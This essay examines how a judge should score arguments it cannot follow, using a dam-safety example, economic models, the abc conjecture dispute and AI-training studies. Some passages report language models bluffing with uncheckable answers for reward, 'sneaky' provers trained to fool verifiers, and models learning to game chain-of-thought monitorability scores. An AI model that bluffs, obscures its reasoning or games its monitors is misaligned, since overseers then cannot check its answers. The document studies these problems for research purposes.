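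Their formula for how likely a proposal is to be good after an explanation has failed gives the same 31% as the opaque pile. Let α be the probability that the proposal is good before anyone explains it. If the sender knows whether it is good and tries to explain only good proposals, the probability after a failure is

(α − αxy) / (1 − αxy).

With α at 0.6 and xy at 0.7, this is 0.18/0.58, or 31%.

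A sender who expects approval anyway has no reason to explain, so a receiver can be worse off when the sender is more trustworthy. Suppose 80 of the 100 dam reports are true, matching the manager's earlier estimate for such reports. That is above the 75% needed for approval, so a manager who cannot follow the reports might approve them all. Nobody then writes clearly, and because 80% of the opaque reports are true, the manager has no reason to stop approving them. The manager earns 0.20 per report, half of what was possible when only 60 were true.

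The manager could get a much higher return from the same engineers. If opaque reports scored 0.55 and never led to approval, honest engineers would make 56 reports clear and the return would be 0.53. Of the remaining 44 opaque reports, 24 (55%) would be true, so the manager would be right not to approve them. Both arrangements can be self-sustaining. Dewatripont and Tirole likewise find that, within a range of trust, the receiver may either approve without an explanation or insist on one, and the sender responds accordingly.

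Speakers may even add complexity when the judge is inclined to approve. *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) models a speaker with a bad product who can copy the complexity of a good one, and a judge who decides how closely to study it. If the judge would otherwise reject the product, speakers simplify, because closer study helps a good product. If the judge would otherwise approve, a harder report can make the judge less selective, so under some conditions even speakers with good products complicate their reports. Given the manager's gains and losses, the manager would otherwise reject at a base rate of 60% and approve at 80%.

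All these results change if speakers do not know whether they are right. Dewatripont and Tirole point out that a failed explanation then carries no information about the proposal. Suppose the base rate is 60% again and engineers can make 70% of their reports clear, whether true or false, at a cost of 0.2. A clear report brings each of them

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.41

on average, and 60% of the opaque reports are true. If the manager scores these at their base rate of 0.6, nobody writes clearly and the return is zero. Under the penalty, engineers write clearly whenever they can, and the return is about 0.32. The manager therefore has more reason to penalise opacity when sincere mistakes are the main worry than when deliberate obfuscation is, provided most arguments can be made clear.

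### A similar threshold in AI training

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a related choice by training small language models. In one task, a model had to say whether a computer program was correct. If it answered "correct", it received a reward b without any check. If it answered "buggy", it also had to supply an input that made the program fail, and it received a reward r only if the input worked. Before training, the models' inputs worked with probability p. On a buggy program, answering "correct" always earned b, while the honest answer earned p × r on average. Models should therefore stay honest when p × r is greater than b. The uncheckable answer, "correct", corresponds to the opaque report.

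The experiments covered seven combinations of models and tasks, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. A run counted as collapsed if the model gave the honest kind of answer on at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the models got better at producing evidence as they trained. When the reward for the honest answer was random, with the same average at the start, every run below 1 collapsed. Speakers may also get better with practice at making a true argument clear, but the dam model fixes this ability at 70%.

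A higher reward for checkable answers did not always help. At a pr/b of 3, both models trained on programs called about half of the correct programs buggy. They had learned to give the kind of answer a checker could reward, even when that answer was wrong, much like an honest expert who gives up a true report because a clear but false one scores higher.

Bottman and Oblomkov had some success with rewarding checkable answers generously at first and cutting the reward once the model had improved. On one set of logic puzzles, three such runs stayed at least 67% honest at a pr/b of 0.92, where p is the success rate before any training. When they trained the same model at that lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was at most 47% at the end. A judge training an AI speaker could likewise give opaque arguments a low score at first and raise it only after the speaker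 has learned to write clear ones.

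## Abstaining or scoring at the base rate

Neither a judge who abstains nor one who scores at the base rate has formed an opinion of the argument itself. But saying "I could not follow this" leaves the question open for someone else, while scoring the argument at 31% gives an answer that others can act on and that may be badly wrong.

The difference matters when someone combines scores. Suppose three managers read the dam report. Two follow it and give it a 90% chance of being right, but the third cannot follow it. If the third abstains, the average stays at 90%, above the 75% the company needs for approval. If the third enters 31%, the share of opaque reports that are true in the worked example, the average drops to 70% and the company refuses, so the manager who understood least has decided the outcome.

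Abstaining has consequences too. If nobody else takes up the report by Friday, the water stays at its present level, which has the same effect for the engineers as a refusal. A judge who abstains should therefore say who decides next and what happens if nobody does.

### When to pass an argument on

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that classifies patterns should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and t for declining. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the machine should answer only when 1 − p is no more than t. If t is 0.2, p must be at least 0.8. If there is no penalty for declining, the machine should answer only when p is 1. With two possible answers and t above 0.5, it should never decline, because one of the two always has at least an even chance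 of being right.

The manager's two errors have different costs, so the manager needs two thresholds. Suppose an outside reviewer who is always right charges 0.2 per report, in the same units as the company's gains and losses. If p is the probability that a report is true, refusing it costs p on average, because refusing a true report forgoes a gain of 1. Approving it costs 3(1 − p) on average, because approving a false report loses 3. Sending it to the reviewer is cheapest when both of these costs are above 0.2, which happens when p is between 0.20 and 0.93.

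The opaque reports fall within this range, since 31% of them are true. Reviewing all 58 costs 11.6 and finds 18 true reports, worth 18 in total, which raises the company's return from 0.40 to 0.46 per report submitted.

The case for a review weakens quickly if the reviewer makes mistakes. A reviewer who is wrong about one report in ten, whether the report is true or false, is worth

0.9p − 0.3(1 − p) − 0.2

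to the company. This beats refusing only when p is above 42%, and beats approving only when p is below 89%. The manager should then refuse the opaque reports without paying for a review.

### Answering only when confident

In *selective prediction*, a judge answers the cases it is confident about and abstains on the rest. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers. Suppose a judge has 100 claims to assess and is 95% sure of its verdict on 40 of them, 80% sure on 30 and 55% sure on 30. If these figures are accurate, answering everything gives an error rate of 21.5%. Abstaining on the 30 least certain claims reduces coverage to 70% and the error rate to 11.4%. Answering only the 40 most certain claims reduces coverage to 40% and the error rate to 5%.

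All of this assumes the judge is *calibrated*, meaning that of the claims it calls 80% likely, about 80% are true. Suppose the manager feels 95% sure of some reports, but only 70% of them are true. Following the thresholds above, the manager approves them without a review and loses 0.2 per report on average. With a reliable reviewer, the manager would have gained 0.5 per report instead.

People are bad at predicting which of two versions of a web page will sell more. Companies often find out by showing the two versions to randomly chosen visitors and recording the sales. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, used 330 of these tests to study selective prediction. For each test, Gemini 3 Flash predicted the winner from screenshots 16 to 20 times.

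Dooskin measured its success with Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the real results, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Accuracy would have been misleading because the new version won about three quarters of the recorded tests, so a judge could do well by always choosing it.

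On the tests with statistically significant results, the model's kappa was 0.108, which might be due to chance. When it answered only if at least 80% of its votes agreed, it covered 49% of all tests, and its kappa on the significant ones rose to 0.311, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.555. But 80% was the best of four thresholds Dooskin tried after seeing the data. Kappa fell to 0.165 when the vote had to be unanimous, though the stricter threshold should have raised it further.

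A second trial used 109 tests that Dooskin had not used to search for a threshold. On the 33 tests where the model's votes were unanimous, its kappa was −0.100 and it was right 75.8% of the time, while always choosing the new version would have been right 93.9% of the time. Thirty-three answers are too few for a firm conclusion, and Dooskin estimates that about 140 are needed. Dooskin's company sells this kind of prediction, though the paper reports its failures as well as its one encouraging result.

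Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience did no better than chance. On 50 of the tests, half of which the old version had won, they were right 48.5% of the time. They were right only 49.3% of the time when highly confident, so abstaining when unsure would not have helped them. They still tended to agree with one another, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.53. Dooskin thinks that experts and AI models have absorbed the same folk wisdom about which pages ought to win. Sixteen repeated votes from the model also carried only about as much information as two independent ones, so a judge that repeatedly asks itself the same question may learn only how strongly it is biased.

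These judges had no argument to follow, and a screenshot may not contain the answer. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reports better results on a different task. Its AI judge compares two chatbot answers and gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold set using human verdicts. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system abstains. On one set of comparisons, it answered almost 80% of cases while agreeing with people more than 80% of the time. The method's guarantee covers only agreement with people, so if they could not follow the answers either, the judge would reproduce their mistakes with the same confidence.

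Zhang and colleagues point out that selective prediction has another limit. It controls the average error rate over cases like those used to set the threshold, but it doesn't limit the chance of accepting any particular false claim. A judge with a 5% error rate could be wrong about every report that contains a certain kind of flood statistics, if such reports are rare. An obfuscator who discovers this will produce many more of those reports, which will raise the error rate.

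### Ignoring arguments that all sound right

Scott Alexander made the best-known case for sticking to the base rate in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, and it seemed obviously right. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously right, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped switching sides after he read other cranks. Several were just as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another, so some of the arguments that convinced him had to be false. He decided to ignore arguments of this kind and accept what professors of archaeology believe.

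Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response, and the arithmetic is short. Bayes' rule says that

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false).

If false arguments convince you as often as true ones, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

The manager's evidence is that the report was opaque, and the fraction need not be 1. In the worked example it is 0.3, so opacity alone lowers the probability from 60% to 31%. A manager can therefore learn something from being unable to follow a report, even while ignoring its contents.

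The fraction is also rarely exactly 1 when the judge finds an argument convincing. If true arguments convince the judge 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, a convincing argument should raise a 60% probability to 69%, but a judge who ignores the argument stays at 60%. Alexander ignores arguments only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

A judge who never updates also cannot learn from an argument that is both true and surprising. Alexander concedes this, and says that only people without his habit can discover that something basic is wrong. In July 2026, Woit reported in *Various and Sundry* that an AI agent had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials. Within 15 hours of its appearance, someone had submitted a largely AI-written physics paper claiming to draw conclusions from it. Woit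 considered that paper worthless but hard to tell apart from many others in its field. A judge with one base rate for AI-written research would have given the counterexample and the paper the same score, although anyone with the right software can check the counterexample by calculation.

The prior may be wrong. Alexander notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird, so people there who refuse to be argued into weird beliefs will go on believing in astrology. A law student who had studied compulsory sterilisation in the United States commented on the essay that the arguments for it had seemed very convincing at the time. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1927 with only one dissent. Ignoring those arguments would have kept only people who already opposed sterilisation from supporting it. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges false beliefs to start from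 and found that they can also hold on to a wrong prior despite arguments against it.

The manager's main difficulty is choosing which past cases to count. Eight in ten reports on old dams may have proved right, but perhaps only five in ten of those that recommended raising the water level. The narrower group is more relevant but smaller, and the engineers will prefer whichever figure is higher. The manager should choose the group before learning what the report concludes, or have someone with no stake in the decision choose it.

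### What a constant score teaches the speaker

As in the worked example, giving every opaque argument the same score leaves the model no reason to prefer a good one to a bad one, but opaque answers still score higher than clear wrong ones. Suppose that writing clearly has no downside for the model and that, as in the worked example, a clear true answer scores 0.95 and a clear false one 0.1. If the model's clear answers to a question are right with probability q, they score 0.1 + 0.85q on average. Opaque answers do better than this if they score 0.31 and q is below about 25%, or if they score 0.6 and q is below about 59%. The model therefore learns to be opaque on the questions it finds hardest, where its developers most need to know whether it is right.

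Abstaining can have a similar effect if developers leave unscored answers out of training. Training makes wrong answers that the judge can follow less likely, which makes other answers more likely, and it does not penalize the opaque ones.

Reviews can restore the missing incentive, but the manager has to decide whether the engineers' scores should depend on the reviews. The table uses the earlier example of the reliable reviewer who charges 0.2, assuming engineers care only about their scores.

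| Which opaque reports go to the reviewer | Average score if true | Average score if false | Company's return per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| All, without affecting scores | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| All, and the verdict becomes the score | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A random half, and the verdict becomes the score | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

Basing every score on the reviewer's verdict gives the lowest return. An honest expert then gets 1 for an opaque report but only 0.75 for a clear one, after subtracting the effort of writing it. So all 60 honest experts stop writing clearly, and the company pays the reviewer to read every true report. The engineers with false conclusions go back to writing clear reports, and the manager wrongly approves four of them.

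Reviewing a random half avoids this. A true opaque report earns 0.5 more than a false one, so the scores reward being right even when nobody at the company can follow the argument. A clear true report still earns more, at 0.75, and obfuscators still get more from an opaque report than the 0.1 they could expect from a clear one. The company earns a little less than it would by reviewing everything and keeping the scores fixed, but an AI model trained on a fixed score would never learn to get its opaque answers right.

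### Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, and mathematicians have been unable to agree on his opaque argument since. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that share no prime factors and satisfy a + b = c. The number d is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6. The conjecture says that c is seldom much larger than d. More exactly, for any ε above zero, c is greater than d^(1+ε) in only finitely many cases.

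Mochizuki's papers were long, introduced many new terms and depended on his extensive earlier work. Three months later, O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that a proof has to convince other mathematicians and that convincing them is the job of whoever claims it. On this view, mathematicians could decline to accept the proof without finding a mistake in it. They could also wait, since they had no deadline for deciding and the conjecture would remain open in the meantime.

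A base-rate score would have been hard to choose. Most claimed proofs of famous conjectures fail, but most papers by established number theorists hold up, and Mochizuki's work belonged to both groups. No base-rate score would have given anyone a reason to look further, either. Between 2012 and 2016, researchers instead held seminars and international workshops on the theory. According to the *Interim Report on IUT Theory* (Project LANA, 2026), many outside experts still could not tell which steps they needed to check.

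In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that it failed in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. The corollary is an inequality between two sizes, and Mochizuki measures sizes on several copies of the number line. When Scholze and Stix tried to match up all the copies consistently, they found that two routes from one copy to another gave different scales. Correcting for the difference introduced a factor so large that the inequality was no longer useful. Mochizuki replied that they had treated distinct objects in his theory as identical.

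The four papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's own institute, but the disagreement continued. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw.

Project LANA is a group of more than ten mathematicians, including Hoshi, who want to check the theory in Lean. They began preparing in 2023 and spent most of 2025 trying to state the disputed step precisely enough for a computer to check. Ordinary words caused some of the trouble. For example, Mochizuki's paper calls two structures of a certain kind "linked", but any two such structures are equivalent in the relevant sense, so the word adds nothing without a stricter definition.

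By July 2026, Project LANA had reduced the dispute to one equation. Mochizuki's theory gives two ways to construct the same kind of map, and the corollary would follow if the two could be made to agree. The group has no proof that they can, but it does not find the equation obviously false. It accepts that the copies in Scholze and Stix's diagram do not match up, but says that Mochizuki's argument does not rely on that diagram. Many members think the original paper contains no proof that could be put into Lean, though not all agree.

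The group therefore still abstains. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) says the group cannot yet tell whether the step is a real gap or one its members have not understood deeply enough. This abstention is much more useful than those of 2012, because other mathematicians now know what they would have to prove.

Woit draws a harsher conclusion from the same report. He says that because nobody can supply an argument for the step, the published argument is not a proof and the journal's refereeing failed. He calls this a non-expert opinion, and one of his readers disputes his view that the gap is the one Scholze and Stix found. Separating the questions resolves part of the disagreement, because a judge can say that a published argument lacks a necessary step and still abstain on whether someone could supply it and whether the conjecture is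 true.

Mochizuki has since taken up Lean himself. His *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) presents Lean as a means of communication as well as verification, and includes skeleton code for the disputed passage. Project LANA welcomes the exchange but says that the code from Mochizuki's side still leaves many parts unproved.

Other people have also tired of the long wait. *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, another post on Woit's blog, says that mathematicians have largely lost interest since 2018. Woit used to check his opinions on the subject with experts, but stopped after they told him it was a waste of time.

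## Scoring opaque arguments down

When judges abstain, someone else has to work out what the speaker meant, as outside mathematicians spent years doing in the abc dispute. An opacity penalty makes the speaker responsible for explaining the argument.

### Making the speaker do the explaining

The main reason to penalize opaque arguments is that readers can spend far more time deciphering them than the writers would need to explain them. The dam engineers already know what their flood statistics mean and which assumptions are shaky, and might need two days to write a clear account. If ten people at the water company each spend three days puzzling over the same chapter, they use 30 days of staff time and may still misunderstand it.

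Contract law has a rule of this kind, called *contra proferentem*. If a term in an insurance policy has two reasonable meanings, a court may choose the one that favours the customer, because the insurer wrote the policy and could have been clearer. If the dam's insurance covers "the works" without saying whether that includes the access road, the insurer pays for the road under this rule. Courts usually apply the rule only when other ways of settling the meaning have failed. Their task is also easier than the manager's, because they understand both meanings and only have to pick one.

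The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted plain-English rules in 1998 for the documents in which companies offer shares to the public. According to *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (Li, 2006), the cover pages and the summary and risk sections must use short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, put complex material in tables or lists where possible, and avoid legal jargon and double negatives. These are the parts an ordinary investor is most likely to read. Some critics objected that companies should write mainly for sophisticated investors because the information is complicated anyway.

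The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying a stricter rule for 2027 that requires every paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say they need the rule because AI tools now let people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The author may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves, and the organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. Under the *Call for Papers*, the committee may also reject a paper without a full review if the writing is so opaque that reviewers would have to reconstruct the main ideas.

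STOC could therefore turn down a correct theorem because its author explains it badly. The organisers have some reason to do this, since a conference is also a place to meet and learn, and a speaker who cannot answer basic questions contributes little to that. The manager has no such reason, because the water company wants a safe dam, and a clear report matters only because it helps the manager find out whether the dam is safe.

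The rule also creates work for the judges. STOC lists 1,665 submissions. If each has a video, watching them all once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. The organisers call the policies experiments, and authors will not hear the decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to say how many sound papers the committee will reject because of the rule.

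### Whether opacity is a sign of something wrong

A penalty is easier to defend if opaque arguments are wrong more often than clear ones. Li tested a version of this idea on 55,719 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2004. One of the measures was the length of the text, and the other was the Fog index, which is

0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

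A text with 25-word sentences and 20% long words scores 18, which counts as unreadable. Companies with lower earnings filed longer and less readable reports, but the difference was small. Readability was a better guide to whether profits would last. Among profitable companies, those with harder reports tended to have profits that faded sooner. This effect was about as large as that of accruals, the part of profit that a company has recorded but not yet received in cash. The version Li published in 2008 reports both findings.

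Li gives a plausible reason for the difference. An annual report's tables show this year's profit, so unclear writing cannot hide it, but they do not show whether the profit will last. Likewise, the manager might worry less about a badly written passage on the height of the wall, which anyone can look up, than about one on the size of future floods.

The Fog index is a crude measure of whether a reader can follow an argument. "The dam is safe because the wall is strong" scores 3.6, far below the level for a children's text, but gives no evidence. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, a review, concludes that difficult language is hard to separate from other kinds of complexity in readability studies. Siano and Wysocki found that how many numbers a text contains largely explains the links that earlier studies found between readability and economic outcomes. Some apparent obfuscation may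 therefore have been a difference in content.

Bushee, Gow and Taylor dealt with this problem by using a comparison group. On an earnings call, managers speak first and then take questions from financial analysts, who have little reason to obfuscate. They used the complexity of the analysts' language to estimate how much complexity the subject required, and treated any extra complexity in the managers' language as obfuscation. They associated this obfuscation with a fall of as much as 12% in liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade the shares. The water company could make a similar comparison between the report and one on a similar dam by engineers who had nothing to gain from the verdict. If the second report explains its flood statistics in four readable pages, the subject does not require the 40 unreadable pages in the first.

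In 2016 David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock looked for obfuscation in scientific fraud by comparing 253 papers retracted for fraudulent data with 253 unretracted papers and 62 retracted for other reasons. The fraudulent papers were harder to read and contained more jargon. This is an average difference between groups, and it would be a poor way to pick out a fraudulent paper. If, for example, 60% of fraudulent papers and 40% of honest ones are hard to read, and one paper in 100 is fraudulent, then only about 1.5% of the hard-to-read papers are fraudulent. A judge who penalised all the hard-to-read papers would penalise about 66 honest papers for each fraudulent one.

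An experiment by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin shows more directly that people use complexity to hide bad news. One player knew a secret number and had to report it truthfully to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player could present the number as a long string of numbers to add up. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. First players chose complex reports more than half the time. This paid off because second players made systematic mistakes. They were apparently too trusting about why a report was complex or too confident that they could work it out.

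These results support an announced penalty, since the players who received complex reports were not suspicious enough on their own. But no report in that experiment needed to be complex, because the sender could always have given a single number. The penalty is harder to justify for the dam, where some true conclusions have no simple version.

### What clarity costs honest experts

An expert who loses points for being hard to follow may simplify until the message is wrong. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, call a related difficulty the *expert/2-message problem*. A competent, well-meaning expert has to address people with very different abilities, but can issue only one message without seeming inconsistent. The choice is between a complex message that is accurate and a simple one that is not. In their model, the effect depends on whether readers can follow the reasoning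 and whether they trust the expert:

| Reader | Complex and accurate message | Simple and inaccurate message |
|---|---|---|
| Can follow, trusts the expert | Accepts it | Notices the inaccuracy and ignores it |
| Can follow, distrusts the expert | Ignores it | Believes the conclusion less than before |
| Cannot follow, trusts the expert | Ignores it | Accepts it |
| Cannot follow, distrusts the expert | Believes the conclusion less than before | Ignores it |

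Suppose 30 people in an audience of 100 can follow an expert's reasoning and 70 cannot, and half of each group trusts the expert. The complex, accurate message persuades 15 people and puts off 35, while the simple, inaccurate one persuades 35 and puts off 15. An expert who wants as many people as possible to believe a true conclusion will therefore choose the inaccurate message whenever most of the audience cannot follow the accurate one.

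Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo illustrate the problem with advice on masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. How well a mask worked depended on its material, its fit and where people wore it. Spain and Italy required masks everywhere, including outdoors, while the United Kingdom required them only indoors. A universal rule is easy to follow, but it can alienate people who see no reason to wear a mask on a solitary walk. Their model leaves out long-term effects, but they suspect that inaccurate messages could eventually make sceptical people trust experts even less.

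A manager who trusts the engineers but cannot follow them is in the third row of the table. If the company penalises opacity, the engineers will score higher by saying "the dam can hold two more metres" than by saying "the dam can hold two more metres if all the spillway gates open and the drains stay clear." The manager would find the first version clear and would not know that conditions had been left out.

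Experts also lose something when they can't use technical language with each other. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) found that precise terminology helps on earnings calls, where managers and analysts both know finance and have little time. The engineers should therefore be free to write most of the report for other engineers, as long as they include a plain summary of the conditions the conclusion depends on. This partly avoids the two-message problem, because the short and long versions make the same claim and readers can choose between them.

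#### The cost in AI training

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between clarity and accuracy in language models. They first trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and later solutions were largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

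The researchers then trained the model, called the *prover*, together with a much smaller model, the *verifier*, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a helpful role and with wrong ones when it played a sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest solutions, which made it harder to fool. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than it had before training, and the contractors could judge its helpful solutions about as well as they could judge the earlier ones. But it was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

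Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions were weaker and hard to read. When the two had equal computing power, the prover performed well but its solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. If so, penalizing opaque arguments may work badly when the judge knows almost nothing about the subject, and a company could do better by asking engineers to write for a reader with some technical training.

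Later work suggests that much of the legibility tax is avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model, the solver, only to find the right answer. They trained another, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, and reduced its reward if it changed the answer. On a test of 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. That gap may overstate the benefit, since Kim and Lee say the single model might have done better if it had been able to reason before writing its proof. They also used small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, although the solutions generally became shorter and better organised.

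*CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) improved readability by deleting text. During training, an editing model cut repetition, unintelligible or irrelevant passages, and anything written after the solution was settled. It edited only correct solutions, and the researchers discarded any edit that made the answer wrong. The main model then learned to prefer the edited versions. Adding this to a standard training method for one 7-billion-parameter model made its solutions to five sets of mathematics problems 20% shorter on average, while its average accuracy went from 52.2% to 52.3%. Much of the text that made these solutions tedious to read evidently did not help the model solve the problems.

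However, a longer argument can be easier to use than a shorter one. Roytburg and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-32B wrote an average of 5,716 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, while Gemma-3-12B wrote 686. Yet OpenReasoning ranked second of 12 for how much its reasoning helped weaker models, and Gemma ranked seventh. A length penalty would have favoured Gemma, the less helpful of the two.

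For the water company, the translator is the most useful of these ideas. The engineers could use whatever analysis is most accurate, and a technical writer could then explain it in plain language. The engineers would have to confirm that the explanation keeps every condition that matters.

### Measuring opacity separately from correctness

A judge who wants to penalise opacity needs to measure it separately from whether they think the argument is right. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers two scales for the reasoning that AI models write out before answering. *Legibility* measures whether the person who asked the question can read and follow the text. *Coverage* measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer.

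| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in another language | None of the necessary steps |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible | A few of them |
| 2 | Partly understandable | Some, but several important ones are missing |
| 3 | Mostly understandable | Most of them |
| 4 | Completely understandable | All of them |

The examples use a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4, whose longest side is 5. A complete explanation in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the question was in English. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it leaves out where the 25 came from. A full explanation followed by a detour into an invented "Newton's law of triangles" scores 4 on both scales if the final answer is still 5, because a reader can see that the detour is nonsense and the reasoning that leads to the answer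 is complete.

Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers, because models often write confusedly when they fail, so scoring incorrect answers too would partly measure ability. The manager does not know which new reports are correct, but could apply the scales to old reports that later proved right. If those usually score 3 or 4 for coverage, a new report that scores 1 is unusual.

An AI model does the scoring. To test it, the researchers damaged good explanations. Scrambling the text or replacing words with nonsense lowered the legibility score, and removing important steps lowered the coverage score. On difficult problems, the five models they tested averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage.

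These scores depend heavily on the reader. GPT-OSS-120B got 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, although its reasoning was among the least helpful to weaker models in Roytburg and colleagues' study. The two studies' questions only partly overlapped, but the more important difference is probably that Emmons and colleagues had a capable AI model score the reasoning, while Roytburg and colleagues had two small models use it. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring model's own ability affects which missing steps it notices. A judge should therefore prefer a test on the kind of reader the argument is meant for. To check that their rankings did not simply reflect reasoning that gave away the answer early, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only the portions before the answer appeared. The rankings stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84.

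Keeping the two scores apart also helps the manager decide what to ask for. A chapter in clear English that never explains how the engineers chose the largest flood is legible but incomplete, and nobody can check the missing step. The manager can't read a complete derivation in unfamiliar notation, but another engineer could check it. Missing steps should therefore lower the engineers' score more than difficult notation does.

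Emmons and colleagues advise against training models on their scores, because models might learn to score high without becoming easier to monitor. Training with an opacity penalty does what they warn against. A developer who uses one should keep a second measure out of training, such as whether weaker models can finish the argument, and check whether it starts to diverge from the opacity score.

### Opponents who create confusion

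If the judge's confusion lowers the engineers' score, anyone who wants them to lose has a reason to confuse the judge. A rival firm could answer a clear report with new terms, irrelevant complications and demands for more detail until the manager gives up. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo point to the tobacco industry, which spent heavily to persuade the public that scientists still disagreed about whether smoking caused lung cancer, even though they broadly agreed that it did.

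A larger penalty for opaque arguments gives a rival more reason to cause confusion. In the worked example, a clear true report scores 0.95. Suppose the rival's reply makes 30% of such reports too confusing to follow. If opaque reports score 0.31, the engineers lose an average of 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.31), or about 0.19 points. If opaque reports score 0, the engineers lose about 0.29. When one side's loss is the other's gain, as in many debates, the larger penalty raises the rival's reward for causing confusion by about half.

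To limit the damage, the manager can write down whether they could follow the engineers' report before they read the rival's reply. Confusion that appears only after reading the reply should not count against the engineers. This does not work in a long exchange, where both sides contribute to the same confusion.

A stronger protection is to penalise only faults that the objector can demonstrate. The rival might object that the conclusion is too sensitive to error because the dam would be unsafe if the largest flood were 10% bigger than the engineers assumed. The manager could ask for the engineers' own software to be rerun with the bigger flood to see whether the dam still passes.

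The rule can also penalize bad objections. Suppose an objector gains 0.2 points for a successful demonstration and loses 0.1 for a failed one. Objecting is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one third. A rival who only has to leave the manager confused faces no such penalty.

Requiring a demonstration also helps when the judge is wrongly confident. The audiences who enjoyed Dr. Fox's lecture would have reported little confusion, so a penalty for confusion would hardly have lowered his score. An objector could still have shown that his conclusions did not depend on anything he said.

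But the manager may be unable to follow the demonstration either. If the rival needs 60 pages of statistics to show that the conclusion is fragile, the manager now has two reports they cannot follow. A confused manager should therefore ask for an explanation, and lower the score at once only for a demonstration that they or a neutral reviewer can check.

### Setting the penalty

As in the worked example, an opaque report should score higher than a clear false one, so that honest experts never gain by saying something false. The company also needs a larger penalty for summaries that omit a condition on which the conclusion depends. Otherwise, engineers can avoid the opacity penalty by oversimplifying. A second engineer can check for such omissions by comparing the summary with the full report, which is much less work than redoing the analysis.

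**A chance to revise** protects experts who write badly. Suppose 12 of the 42 reports that could be clear are opaque because of bad writing. The opaque pile then holds 30 true reports and 40 false ones, so 43% are true. If the manager sends them all back with a note on where the explanation broke down, the 12 return clear, and at a 95% approval rate they are worth 11.4 to the company. The obfuscators have no reason to revise, since a clear version would score only 0.1. Only 31% of the reports left in the pile are then true, so the manager has better grounds for suspicion.

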